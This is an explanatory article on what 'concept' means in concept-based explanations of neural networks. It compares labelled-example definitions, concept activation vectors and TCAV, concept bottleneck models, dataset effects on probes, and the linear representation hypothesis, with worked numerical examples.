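# What Counts as a Concept in Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

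## Concept-based explanations and the missing definition

A concept-based explanation explains the output of a neural network in terms such as "striped", "wheel" or "envy" rather than pixels, fragments of words or the raw numbers inside the network. It is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models understandable to people. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), an early example that much later work builds on, used concepts to look for gender and racial bias in image classifiers and to compare a medical model with a doctor's criteria.

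Researchers have not agreed on what a concept is. Some define it as a set of example pictures that a person has chosen, and others as a pattern in the network's internal numbers, or as anything the network uses, whether or not people have a word for it. So a claim like "this network uses the concept striped" can be true under one definition and false under another.

### One network and one zebra

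A network might sort photographs into a thousand classes, one of which is "zebra". It receives each photograph as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, each computed by one unit of the layer, called a neuron. The last layer gives a score for every class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

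The list that one layer produces for one photograph is an activation vector. If the layer has *m* neurons, the vector has *m* entries and marks a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Every possible input photograph has a point in this space. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier evidence that in the late layers of large image classifiers, images with nearby points tend to look alike to people. But no entry in the vector is labeled "striped". The network learned from pictures with labels like "zebra", so if it has anything like the concept striped, nobody taught it that concept directly.

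Researchers usually look for a concept such as stripes by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. They run photographs of striped things and photographs of other things through the network, record the activation vectors at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups of vectors apart. If the probe also sorts new photographs correctly, the layer holds information from which stripedness can be recovered. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. The probe is not part of the network, and as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, it may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe could detect stripes in the activations of a network that recognises zebras by their outline alone.

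### "Because it is striped"

The main alternative to concept-based explanations for images is the pixel heat map, or saliency map, which shows how strongly the class score would react to a small change in each pixel. On a zebra photograph, the animal's flank might light up. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but the flank is striped, furry, curved, and black and white, and the map looks the same whichever of these properties mattered. It also covers only one photograph. A concept-based explanation such as "because it is striped" names one property and can hold for the whole class. Kim and colleagues compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures and found that striped was the most important for "zebra". *FastCAV* (2025) also finds that "striped" influences the class, with two different ways of computing the result.

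Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read heat maps. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell. Fifty online workers then saw heat maps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This result counts against the two kinds of heat map tested. It is weaker evidence for concepts, because the workers never saw any concept scores, which Kim and colleagues compared with the known answer themselves.

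### A field without an agreed definition

Ghorbani and colleagues, who wanted to extract concepts automatically by clustering patches of images, conceded that a precise definition is "not easy" and listed three desirable properties instead:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, as a patch of striped hide does and a single pixel does not, and different people attach similar meanings to it.
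- *Coherency*: examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
- *Importance*: the concept has to be present for the network to classify members of the class correctly.

People judge meaningfulness and coherency, while importance depends on the network, and nothing guarantees that the same thing will have all three properties. The paper's tests give some sign of this problem. Thirty people tried to pick the odd one out of six image patches, and they succeeded 99% of the time for the extracted concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. But when asked to name an extracted concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. The 99% and 56% figures are not directly comparable, since picking one of six pictures is easier than choosing the same word as other people. Still, participants seem to have been surer about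 which patches belonged together than about what concept the patches showed.

To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted patches of a class's top four concepts at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including zebra, the network named the right class for more than 80% of these images. This shows that the patches, such as pieces of zebra hide, were sufficient for the prediction, but under the definition an important concept must be necessary. In a test that came closer to showing necessity, they removed the top five concepts from photographs, and the network failed on more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly.

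A survey of the field took a different route and sorted what was already there. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from 2017 to July 2023. In the first version of the survey, Poeta and colleagues (2023) had already observed that even similar studies read the word "concept" differently. They start from a textbook line that counts every abstraction as a concept, whether it is a colour, a thing or an idea, and then distinguish four kinds, with the recognition of birds as their example:

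- A *symbolic concept* is an attribute that people define in advance, such as "beak". It generally requires pictures that someone has annotated.
- An *unsupervised concept basis* is a cluster of similar samples that the network has learned, such as a group of green birds. It may or may not match a human category.
- A *prototype* is a training sample or part of one, such as the pattern of a hooked beak. The network has to encode prototypes in its own weights, so they occur only in networks built for the purpose.
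- A *textual concept* is a piece of a written description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". An external language model can supply it.

This organizes the literature well, but it sorts concepts mostly by where they come from and leaves open what a concept is inside a network. "Beak" is a symbolic concept whether one neuron responds to beaks or the information is spread across a thousand neurons.

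Even the survey's own definition changed when it was cited. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) credit the survey with the view that concepts are high-level features of the input that people can interpret and that matter to the model's decisions. The survey's glossary defines a concept more loosely, as a high-level abstraction that humans can understand and that captures key patterns in data. This definition does not include importance to the model. If a network ignores stripes completely, striped is still a concept under the glossary's definition, though the network doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues' wording would mean that striped is not a concept for this network. It would also make it pointless to ask whether a concept matters to the network, since every concept would matter by definition.

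Lee and colleagues use a third notion, in which a concept is anything natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". They call this notion the most common in the field. They also mention a fourth from symbolic AI, where a concept is a logical predicate characterized by its relations to other concepts, and they consider it underexplored.

Later papers add more definitions. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model", which places them in the network rather than in the data. Two papers from 2026 that set out to unify the field give different definitions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats concepts as hidden random variables on which the network's activations depend. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework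 of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function from inputs to numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They drop the requirement, shared by most of the other definitions, that a concept have a natural human description.

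### Three questions for any definition

These definitions are easier to compare by their answers to three questions:

- What falls under the concept?
- What in the network carries it?
- Does it belong to the person or to the network?

The things that fall under a concept are its extension. The extension of "striped" includes zebras, deckchairs and some shirts. Kůr and colleagues allow for degrees of membership, using a function *c* that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1. A zebra might get 1, a plain brown horse 0, and an okapi, which has stripes only on its legs and rump, something in between. This definition is precise but very permissive. A function that gives 1 to every photograph whose pixel values add up to an even number also qualifies as a concept, although nobody would use it in an explanation.

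A concept's extension also differs from the attributes its members share. Poeta and colleagues include both in the formal definition in their appendix, where a concept is a pair made up of a set of objects and a set of attributes. The attributes must be exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects must be exactly those that have all the attributes. Which pairs qualify depends on the collection of objects. If the only striped things in a set of photographs are zebras, then everything striped there also has hooves, so "striped" alone is not a concept but "striped and hooved" is. If the set also includes a striped deckchair, "striped" and "striped and hooved" are separate concepts. The definition does not mention neural networks, so it does not specify what carries a concept.

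Kůr and colleagues split the network at one layer. The part before the split, *h*, turns an input *x* into an activation vector *h*(*x*), and the part after it, *g*, turns that vector into an output. An extractor *e* maps the activation vector to a number between 0 and 1. If *e*(*h*(*x*)) is close to *c*(*x*) for the pictures a researcher has labelled, then *e* shows where in the layer the concept is found. The extractor might use a single neuron, a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, or something more complicated.

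The same notation helps with the question of ownership, because either function can come first. If a person first fixes *c*, by deciding what counts as striped, and then searches for a matching *e*, the concept is human-defined. A researcher may instead start by finding some *e* in the network's activations without any labels. Then *c* is whatever *e* picks out, and this model-native concept may or may not have a name. Kim and colleagues, who start from the human side, describe an interpretation as a translation from the network's space into the space of human concepts, and they accept that it will never cover all of that space. Barez and colleagues point to the opposite gap, since most research looks at concepts that people readily understand and leaves underexplored those that matter to a network but fit no human category.

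### Five positions and one claim

Five positions run through the literature:

- A concept is a set of labelled examples, or an attribute that people have annotated.
- A concept is a direction in activation space, along which it grows stronger.
- A concept is a larger shape in activation space, such as a subspace, a region or a curved surface.
- A concept is a causal variable, something one could change while holding everything else fixed and so change the output.
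- A concept is a unit that the network itself uses, for instance one of those found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions.

Each of them gives the statement "the network uses the concept striped" a different meaning. One of the tests below is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see what effect it has.

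| If a concept is | the claim means | and a researcher can test it this way |
|---|---|---|
| a set of labelled examples | the network's activations separate what people labelled striped from the rest | train a probe on some of the labels and see whether it predicts the others |
| a direction | a small step in that direction raises the zebra score | measure the effect on many zebra photographs, as Kim and colleagues did |
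| a larger shape | the activation vectors of zebras lie within the shape that striped things occupy | count how many do |
| a causal variable | stripes make a difference when all else stays the same | intervene: edit the stripes out of a photograph and compare the outputs |
| a unit of the network's own | some unit found without labels responds to stripes and feeds the zebra score | find the units first, look for a match, then switch it off |

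When the tests conflict, there is no established correct answer to check them against. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states that interpretability lacks true concept labels and that what a researcher can discover depends on the tools available. It gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

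It is easy to construct cases where definitions of a concept conflict. Suppose that every striped picture in a researcher's collection is also black and white, and that the network recognises zebras by their colours. A probe trained on this collection may well respond to the colours instead of the stripes, and it will still do well on other pictures from the collection. Moving the network's activations in the probe's direction will raise the zebra score, since zebras are black and white. But editing a zebra photograph to turn the stripes into blotches, without changing the colours, hardly affects the score. The network therefore uses the concept "striped" if a concept is a set of labelled pictures, but not if it is a causal variable.

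## A concept as a set of labelled examples or attributes

The most direct way to define "striped" is to have people label things as striped or not striped before anyone looks inside a network. On this view, the concept is the labelling, and a network can only match it more or less closely.

### Example sets and attribute lists

Some researchers define a concept by collecting positive examples, which have it, and negative examples, which lack it. Kim and colleagues defined "striped" this way, without having to describe what the striped pictures had in common. Others list attributes first, then label every item in a dataset for each one.

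In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used attribute lists to train networks that first predict human-defined concepts and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. One task was to identify bird species in a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without expertise in birds had labelled the photographs for 312 attributes, with one worker per photograph. Each attribute is yes-or-no, so "wing color" becomes "wing color red", "wing color brown" and so on (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021).

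The workers' labels were noisy. For birds of the same species, some workers marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 attributes.

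Their other task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, where each image kept its own labels from radiologists. They dropped every clinical sign that was absent from at least 95% of the training images. This removed eight of the 18 signs, including cysts, because the networks had too few positive examples to learn them and graded the knees less accurately with those signs included.

Both filters make sense for training a network, but they also change what the labels define. Cysts were dropped for being rare, although to a radiologist a cyst is as good a concept as a bone spur. The vote on birds had a larger effect, because it made "black wings" describe what is typical of a species rather than what a photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on only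 about 82% of the pairs of image and attribute, so the same word applies to different images depending on which set one uses. Restricting the comparison to labels that the workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84%. The labels can differ because the wing or leg is out of view, because males and females of a species look different, or because the worker made a mistake.

### The formal version

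Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give this view a mathematical form. They pair a set of sentences *T* with a set of objects *M*, much as Poeta and colleagues pair attributes with objects, and connect the two with a pair of functions:

- *β*(*T*) is the set of all objects for which every sentence in *T* is true.
- *γ*(*M*) is the set of all sentences that are true of every object in *M*.

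The pair is a concept if *M* = *β*(*T*) and *T* = *γ*(*M*), so that each set determines the other. Their example has five pictures and four sentences:

| Picture | red | one, and not a fruit | zero | even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red numeral 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| red numeral 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| numeral 1 in another colour | no | yes | no | no |
| numeral 0 in another colour | no | no | yes | yes |
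| red fruit | yes | no | no | no |

*β* maps the sentence "red" to the red 1, the red 0 and the red fruit. The only sentence true of all three is "red", so *γ* maps them back to "red", and the sentence and the three examples together form a concept. The red 1 and the red 0 alone don't form one, because the only sentence they share is "red", which *β* maps to the fruit as well.

Barbiero and colleagues add that more sentences make a concept more specific, and give "red" and "zero" together as an example. By their definition this pair is incomplete, because "even" is also true of the only picture that fits both, the red 0. The concept has to be "red, zero and even". In this collection "zero" and "even" are true of exactly the same pictures, so any concept that includes one must include the other.

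The probabilistic version covers cases where membership is uncertain. A function *g* takes a picture *x* and returns the probability that it belongs to *M*:

*P*(*C* = 1 | *X* = *x*) = *g*(*x*)

Here *C* is 1 if the picture falls under the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A value of 0.9 for "red" means the picture is probably red. This differs from the degrees of membership that Kůr and colleagues allow, where a value of 0.5 can describe an animal that is definitely half striped. Bottleneck models like those of Koh and colleagues output probabilities.

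Barbiero and colleagues need all this to say when a person can interpret a network. They require the person and the network to reach the same result from the same input after translation between their vocabularies, so they also need a test for the translation. A translation is sound if it keeps the sentences matched to the same objects. If two pictures are red but only one shows a 1, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") is not, because it describes only one of the pictures.

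Barbiero and colleagues point out that the test can accept reversed labels, because it depends only on which objects satisfy which sentences. Suppose a network's output labelled "unum" ("one") responds to zeros and its output labelled "nulla" ("none") responds to ones. Translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" passes the test, and the person and the network will agree on which numbers are even. But anyone who knows Latin would say the network's labels are reversed. Something besides the test has to rule this out, such as training the network on human labels from the start.

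### Labelling envy

Abstract concepts are harder to label than wing colours. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets of short texts to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy inside language models. They began with a written definition of each concept. Ambition, for instance, is a character's desire to achieve a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage. To arrive at the definitions, they labelled examples independently, added criteria they had applied without writing them down, and removed criteria that made no difference. After two or three rounds, the definition and the labels matched, much as *T* and *M* do in the formal version.

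They then took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, as templates. The language model GPT-4o rewrote each template twice with roughly the same sentence structure, once with the concept present and once with it absent. In one template, Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. In the positive version for ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, and in the negative version, Sarah needs the followers to see something. The researchers removed pairs that mentioned the concept outright, such as any with a word beginning "ambit" or "aspir". GPT-4o also relabelled every text using the written definition, and the researchers kept only pairs with one positive and one negative label.

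Four people independently checked samples of the labels for ambition and envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One person checked samples of the labels for investigation and democracy. The last column of the table gives a probe's accuracy on texts not used to train it. The probe's input was the activation vector for the last word fragment of each text in the final layer of Llama-3-8B, one of seven models tested.

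| Concept | Texts | Annotators | GPT-4o's labels match people's | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ambition | 11,854 | 4 | 98% | 92% |
| investigation | 8,296 | 1 | 92% | 92% |
| democracy | 10,270 | 1 | 92% | 95% |
| envy | 15,350 | 4 | 93% | 94% |

The 98% and 93% for ambition and envy apply to fairly clear cases, because Abdelwahab and colleagues first set aside the texts on which their annotators disagreed or hesitated most. The democracy probe matched GPT-4o's labels more often than those labels matched the human annotator's, although on different texts. The probe may therefore have partly learned GPT-4o's way of labelling democracy. One positive example is a remark that "the online community could decide", which only loosely fits a definition that begins with a system of governance.

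Two controls tested whether the probes had learned the concepts by themselves instead of reading them from the activation vectors. Training on randomised labels or inputs reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. Shrinking the ambition probe from 4,096 parameters to 80 lowered its accuracy at the final layer by only four percentage points. Both results suggest that the activation vectors carry the information.

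One weakness of the dataset is that its pairs match in sentence structure but differ in vocabulary. Before a language model's first layer, each word fragment has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on its neighbours. A probe that received only the average of these vectors still reached 87% for ambition, so the choice of words provides most of the information needed to identify the concept, even without the word "ambition" itself.

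Results differed on longer texts, for which Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present in only two of the sentences. A probe that used a running average failed to track the concept. For ambition, the output of a probe on the latest word's activation vector rose above 0.5, on average, in the two ambitious sentences and fell again afterwards, so Llama-3-8B does more than count words. The researchers chose the layer by how well it performed on these same stories, which makes the pattern look somewhat clearer than it would on new ones.

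### Why define concepts by labels

Anyone who doubts a probe for envy can read its labelled sentences and dispute the labels, which is hardly possible with a list of 4,096 numbers. Disagreement about the labels can also be measured, as with the kappa of 0.75.

The same set can be used with every network. Abdelwahab and colleagues used theirs on models from three families. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which need a lot of computation to train for each new model, and where the researcher can't choose the concepts in advance. Shared labels also make networks comparable. When Koh and colleagues trained probes on an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models on the same attributes. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so both figures make the networks look better than they are, but the comparison is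 still meaningful.

The best argument for defining concepts with labels may be that it allows a negative result. If people label examples of envy in advance, a researcher can discover that a network has nothing corresponding to it, which is impossible if only what the network uses counts as a concept.

### Hearts and kidneys

The main difficulty is that two concepts can differ in meaning and still apply to exactly the same things. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may be true of all the same creatures. If they are, any set of animals correctly labelled for hearts is also correctly labelled for kidneys, and a larger set doesn't distinguish the two concepts.

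The formal definition has the same problem, even though it includes sentences as well as objects. If the same objects satisfy "has a heart" and "has a kidney", then *γ* returns both sentences whenever it returns one, and the two merge into a single concept, as "zero" and "even" did.

With the bird labels, for example, all photographs of a species have the same 112 answers after the majority vote, and no other species has quite the same set. So "has black wings" is true of exactly the photographs that show one of a fixed list of species. Saralajew and colleagues note that a network could get every attribute right by recognising the species and looking up the answers, without examining the wings. The original labels don't allow this because they vary from photograph to photograph. Classifiers given only those labels named the right species at most 37.5% of the time.

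The difference matters because the two concepts can give different labels to new inputs. A network that detects black wings and one that infers them from the species will give the same answer for an ordinary crow but different answers for a crow with white wings. Scores on the original collection don't predict which answer a given network will give.

### One network, two sets of examples

The labels for a concept can also vary while the word stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used concept labels from either ADE20k (19,733 images) or Pascal (10,103 images), and the explanations differed between the two datasets with all three methods they tried.

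The simplest method predicts the network's output from the labelled contents of a picture. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset.

Another method names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names with ADE20k than with Pascal according to the main text, and 69 according to the supplement. One got the name "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their named concepts.

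For the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. A concept activation vector is the direction that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. They computed one vector per concept from each collection and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, although the probes from both collections detected their concepts well. This result is harder to interpret than the other two because a layer with hundreds of neurons usually has many directions that separate the same two groups of pictures.

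The likely cause is that the collections show different things under the same labels. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A probe for "bed" trained on Pascal may therefore partly detect the people and animals lying on beds.

If a concept is just a labelled set of examples, then ADE20k and Pascal define two different concepts called "dog". Someone could reasonably say instead that "dog" covers all dogs and that the two datasets are different samples of them. But a probe learns from the sample, so the explanation would still depend on which dataset the researcher used.

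### Matched pairs and better samples

Better examples can narrow both gaps. Matched pairs address the problem of shared extensions by changing one property and keeping the rest. A written example can even describe something that doesn't exist, such as a creature with a heart and no kidneys. But matched pairs are hard to write in practice. In the pairs for ambition, Jake's sentence and Sarah's differ in much more than ambition. For some concepts, no example can separate the two properties. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, although one network might compare sides and another angles.

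Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset whose examples resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the last layer of the scene network on each dataset, with the network's own predictions as the target. The retrained version reproduced 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is the better source of examples for this network, though still not a close match to its training data.

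The two remedies conflict. If nearly everything striped in the training data is a zebra, stripes and zebras will also occur together in a faithful sample. Matched pairs separate them by including kinds of images that the network rarely or never saw in training, on which it may behave unusually. A faithful sample suits a researcher who wants to describe how the network handles typical photographs, but finding out whether it responds to the stripes or to the zebra requires matched pairs.

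Neither remedy determines how to classify cases that nobody labelled. Abdelwahab and colleagues told GPT-4o that the negative texts must be irrelevant to the concept and must not show its opposite. A story about a woman who has given up all her goals is therefore neither a positive nor a negative example of ambition. The probe will still give the story a score between 0 and 1, and another probe that agrees with the first on all 11,854 texts could give it a very different score.

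Defining a concept by labelled examples also doesn't determine where in a network the concept is represented. In Llama-3-8B, probes for envy were right 95% of the time at layer 15 and 94% at layer 32. Both probes detect envy under this definition because both match the labels on most of the sentences, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one layer over the other.

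## A concept as a direction in activation space

Unlike a set of labelled examples, a direction in activation space belongs to a particular layer and gives every input a value, including inputs that nobody has labelled. The value is how far the input's activation vector lies along the direction. On this view, a network represents "striped" more or less strongly in any photograph.

### From examples to a direction

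Kim and colleagues still use labelled examples, but to find the direction. Their probe is a linear classifier that separates striped photographs from random ones at one layer. It multiplies each neuron's output by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the photograph as striped if the total is above a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line if the layer has two neurons and a hyperplane if it has more. The weights form a vector at right angles to this boundary. Scaled to length 1, this vector *v* is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" at that layer.

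The next step is to see how the score for a class responds to a small move along *v*. Here *h*(*x*) is again the activation vector for photograph *x*, and *g*ₖ turns it into the score for class *k*. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*ₖ(*h*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*g*ₖ lists how fast the score rises with each neuron, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Kim and colleagues then compute the fraction of the class's photographs, *X*ₖ, for which the sensitivity is positive. They call the method TCAV, for testing with CAVs:

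TCAV score = |{*x* in *X*ₖ : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*ₖ|

If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so the score would be the same if all 90 sensitivities were tiny.

Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures, and they discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

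The best evidence for TCAV comes from a test on captioned pictures, where it was roughly known what each network relied on. Networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture to recognize cucumbers, and the TCAV score for the picture rose accordingly. TCAV also gave a plausible explanation for errors in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, the score was high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

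### A layer with two neurons

If a layer has only two neurons, its activations for each photograph are a point on a plane. A simple way to find a direction for stripes is to subtract the average point of the other photographs from the average point of the striped ones.

In a two-dimensional activation space, three striped photographs lie at (3, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), and three other photographs lie at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The striped photographs average (10/3, 2) and the others average (2/3, 2). The difference is (8/3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.6, −0.8), the score's sensitivity in this direction is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

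Now suppose the striped photographs were all taken outdoors, and outdoor light raises the second neuron's activation by 2. The striped examples then lie at (3,3), (4,4) and (3,5). Their average is (10/3, 4), the difference is (8/3, 2), and the direction becomes (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If every zebra photograph has the same gradient, the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0, although the network and the zebra photographs have not changed.

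A classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both groups would still give the direction (1,0), because a vertical line halfway between the groups leaves the widest gap. The same six photographs therefore give a sensitivity of 0.6 with one standard method and 0 with another.

In other cases the difference of averages does better than the classifier. Suppose the first neuron responds to stripes and brightness, and the second only to brightness. A classifier can cancel out the brightness by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, which gives the direction (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to a photograph raises only the first neuron's activation, so the concept moves activations along (1, 0). The difference of averages finds this direction as long as both groups are equally bright. With the gradient from before, the sensitivity is 0.99 along the classifier's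 direction and 0.6 along (1, 0).

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in real networks. The researchers inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and measured how the activation vectors changed. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined most closely, the difference of averages was closer to the measured change than the classifier's weights were, but the weights separated the two groups better. So the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves the activations.

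### Layers, mixtures and positions

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether CAVs are consistent across layers, whether they represent a single concept, and whether they depend on where in the image the concept appears. For some of the tests they generated images of coloured, textured shapes, which let them control which properties occurred together.

Let *f* be the part of the network between an earlier layer and a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at the later layer:

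*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂ for every input

They proved that this requires *f* to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁. Almost no real network will meet this condition. The standard is strict, though, and two directions that fail it can still lead to the same conclusion about a class.

Nicolson and colleagues measured whether the layers of an image classifier agreed on if a concept counted for or against a class. On their scale, 1 means that all layers agree and 0 means that they split evenly. The layers usually agreed, with an average score of 0.87 over 16 concepts and six classes. But 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In one case, "striped" counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer and made no difference at earlier ones. The CAVs were more than 96%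 accurate at all these layers, so accuracy gives no reason to trust one layer over another.

To test for entanglement, their term for mixtures of concepts, they trained networks on three sets of shapes. Red and triangular were independent in the first set, only triangles could be red in the second, and the two always occurred together in the third. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each set, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The CAV for "red" also pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue".

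In the second network, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", which has nothing to do with colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. That shows the network can recognise striped triangles without red. But since every red shape in its training data was a triangle, it could still have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing it on red striped squares would have helped to settle whether it did.

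The test of image position gave clearer results. CAVs trained on examples with stripes on the left differed from those trained on examples with stripes on the right. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAVs scored high, while the right-hand ones often scored no differently from random directions. Researchers can use this method to test whether a network is sensitive to position. But a CAV labelled "striped" may represent "striped, on the left" if the stripes in its training examples happen to be on the left.

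Nicolson and colleagues also trained CAVs for the signs that doctors use to recognise melanoma. With random skin images as the negative examples, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", probably because both had the same negative examples. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and fitted medical knowledge, so someone who hadn't checked the CAVs could easily have trusted the scores.

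### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks in general encode concepts as directions. In a 2023 talk about language models, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and said he had soon stopped asking whether it was true and started asking what it meant.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify three meanings of the idea that a concept is a direction. The concept might be a direction shared by many pairs of words, a direction that a probe can read, or a vector that changes the model's output when added to its activations (steering). They set out to show that the three are connected.

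A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector λ(*x*). It also has a vector γ(*y*) for every word *y*, and the probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)). Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as the change from male to female. They specify it with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that respect, like "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all other such pairs point in the same direction, γ_W.

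The link to probing follows from the formula for the probabilities:

log [*P*(queen | *x*) / *P*(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ(*x*) · γ_W, so γ_W is a linear probe for whether the next word will be male or female.

Steering a concept may require a vector other than the concept's own direction. Suppose the direction for male to female is (1,0) and the direction for English to French is (1,1). Adding (1,0) to λ(*x*) makes a female word more likely, but also a French word, because (1,0) · (1,1) = 1. Adding (1,−1) changes only the gender, because (1,−1) · (1,0) = 1 and (1,−1) · (1,1) = 0.

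Park and colleagues connect the two vectors by changing how they measure angles. The usual rule is the dot product, but nothing in training favours it. One can stretch or skew all the word vectors, adjust the context vectors to compensate, and get exactly the same probabilities. They therefore look for a causal inner product, a rule that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. In the example, this rule works:

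⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*₁*b*₁ − *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁ + 2*a*₂*b*₂

The rule gives 0 for (1,0) and (1,1), so gender and language are now perpendicular. For (1,0) and any vector *b*, it gives *b*₁ − *b*₂, which is the ordinary dot product of *b* with (1,−1). It therefore turns the probe (1,0) into the steering vector (1,−1). Park and colleagues proved that this works in general if there are enough independent concepts, so word pairs alone yield both a probe and a steering vector. In practice, they estimate the rule from the covariance of the model's word vectors, assuming that a random word's value for one concept is statistically independent of its value for another.

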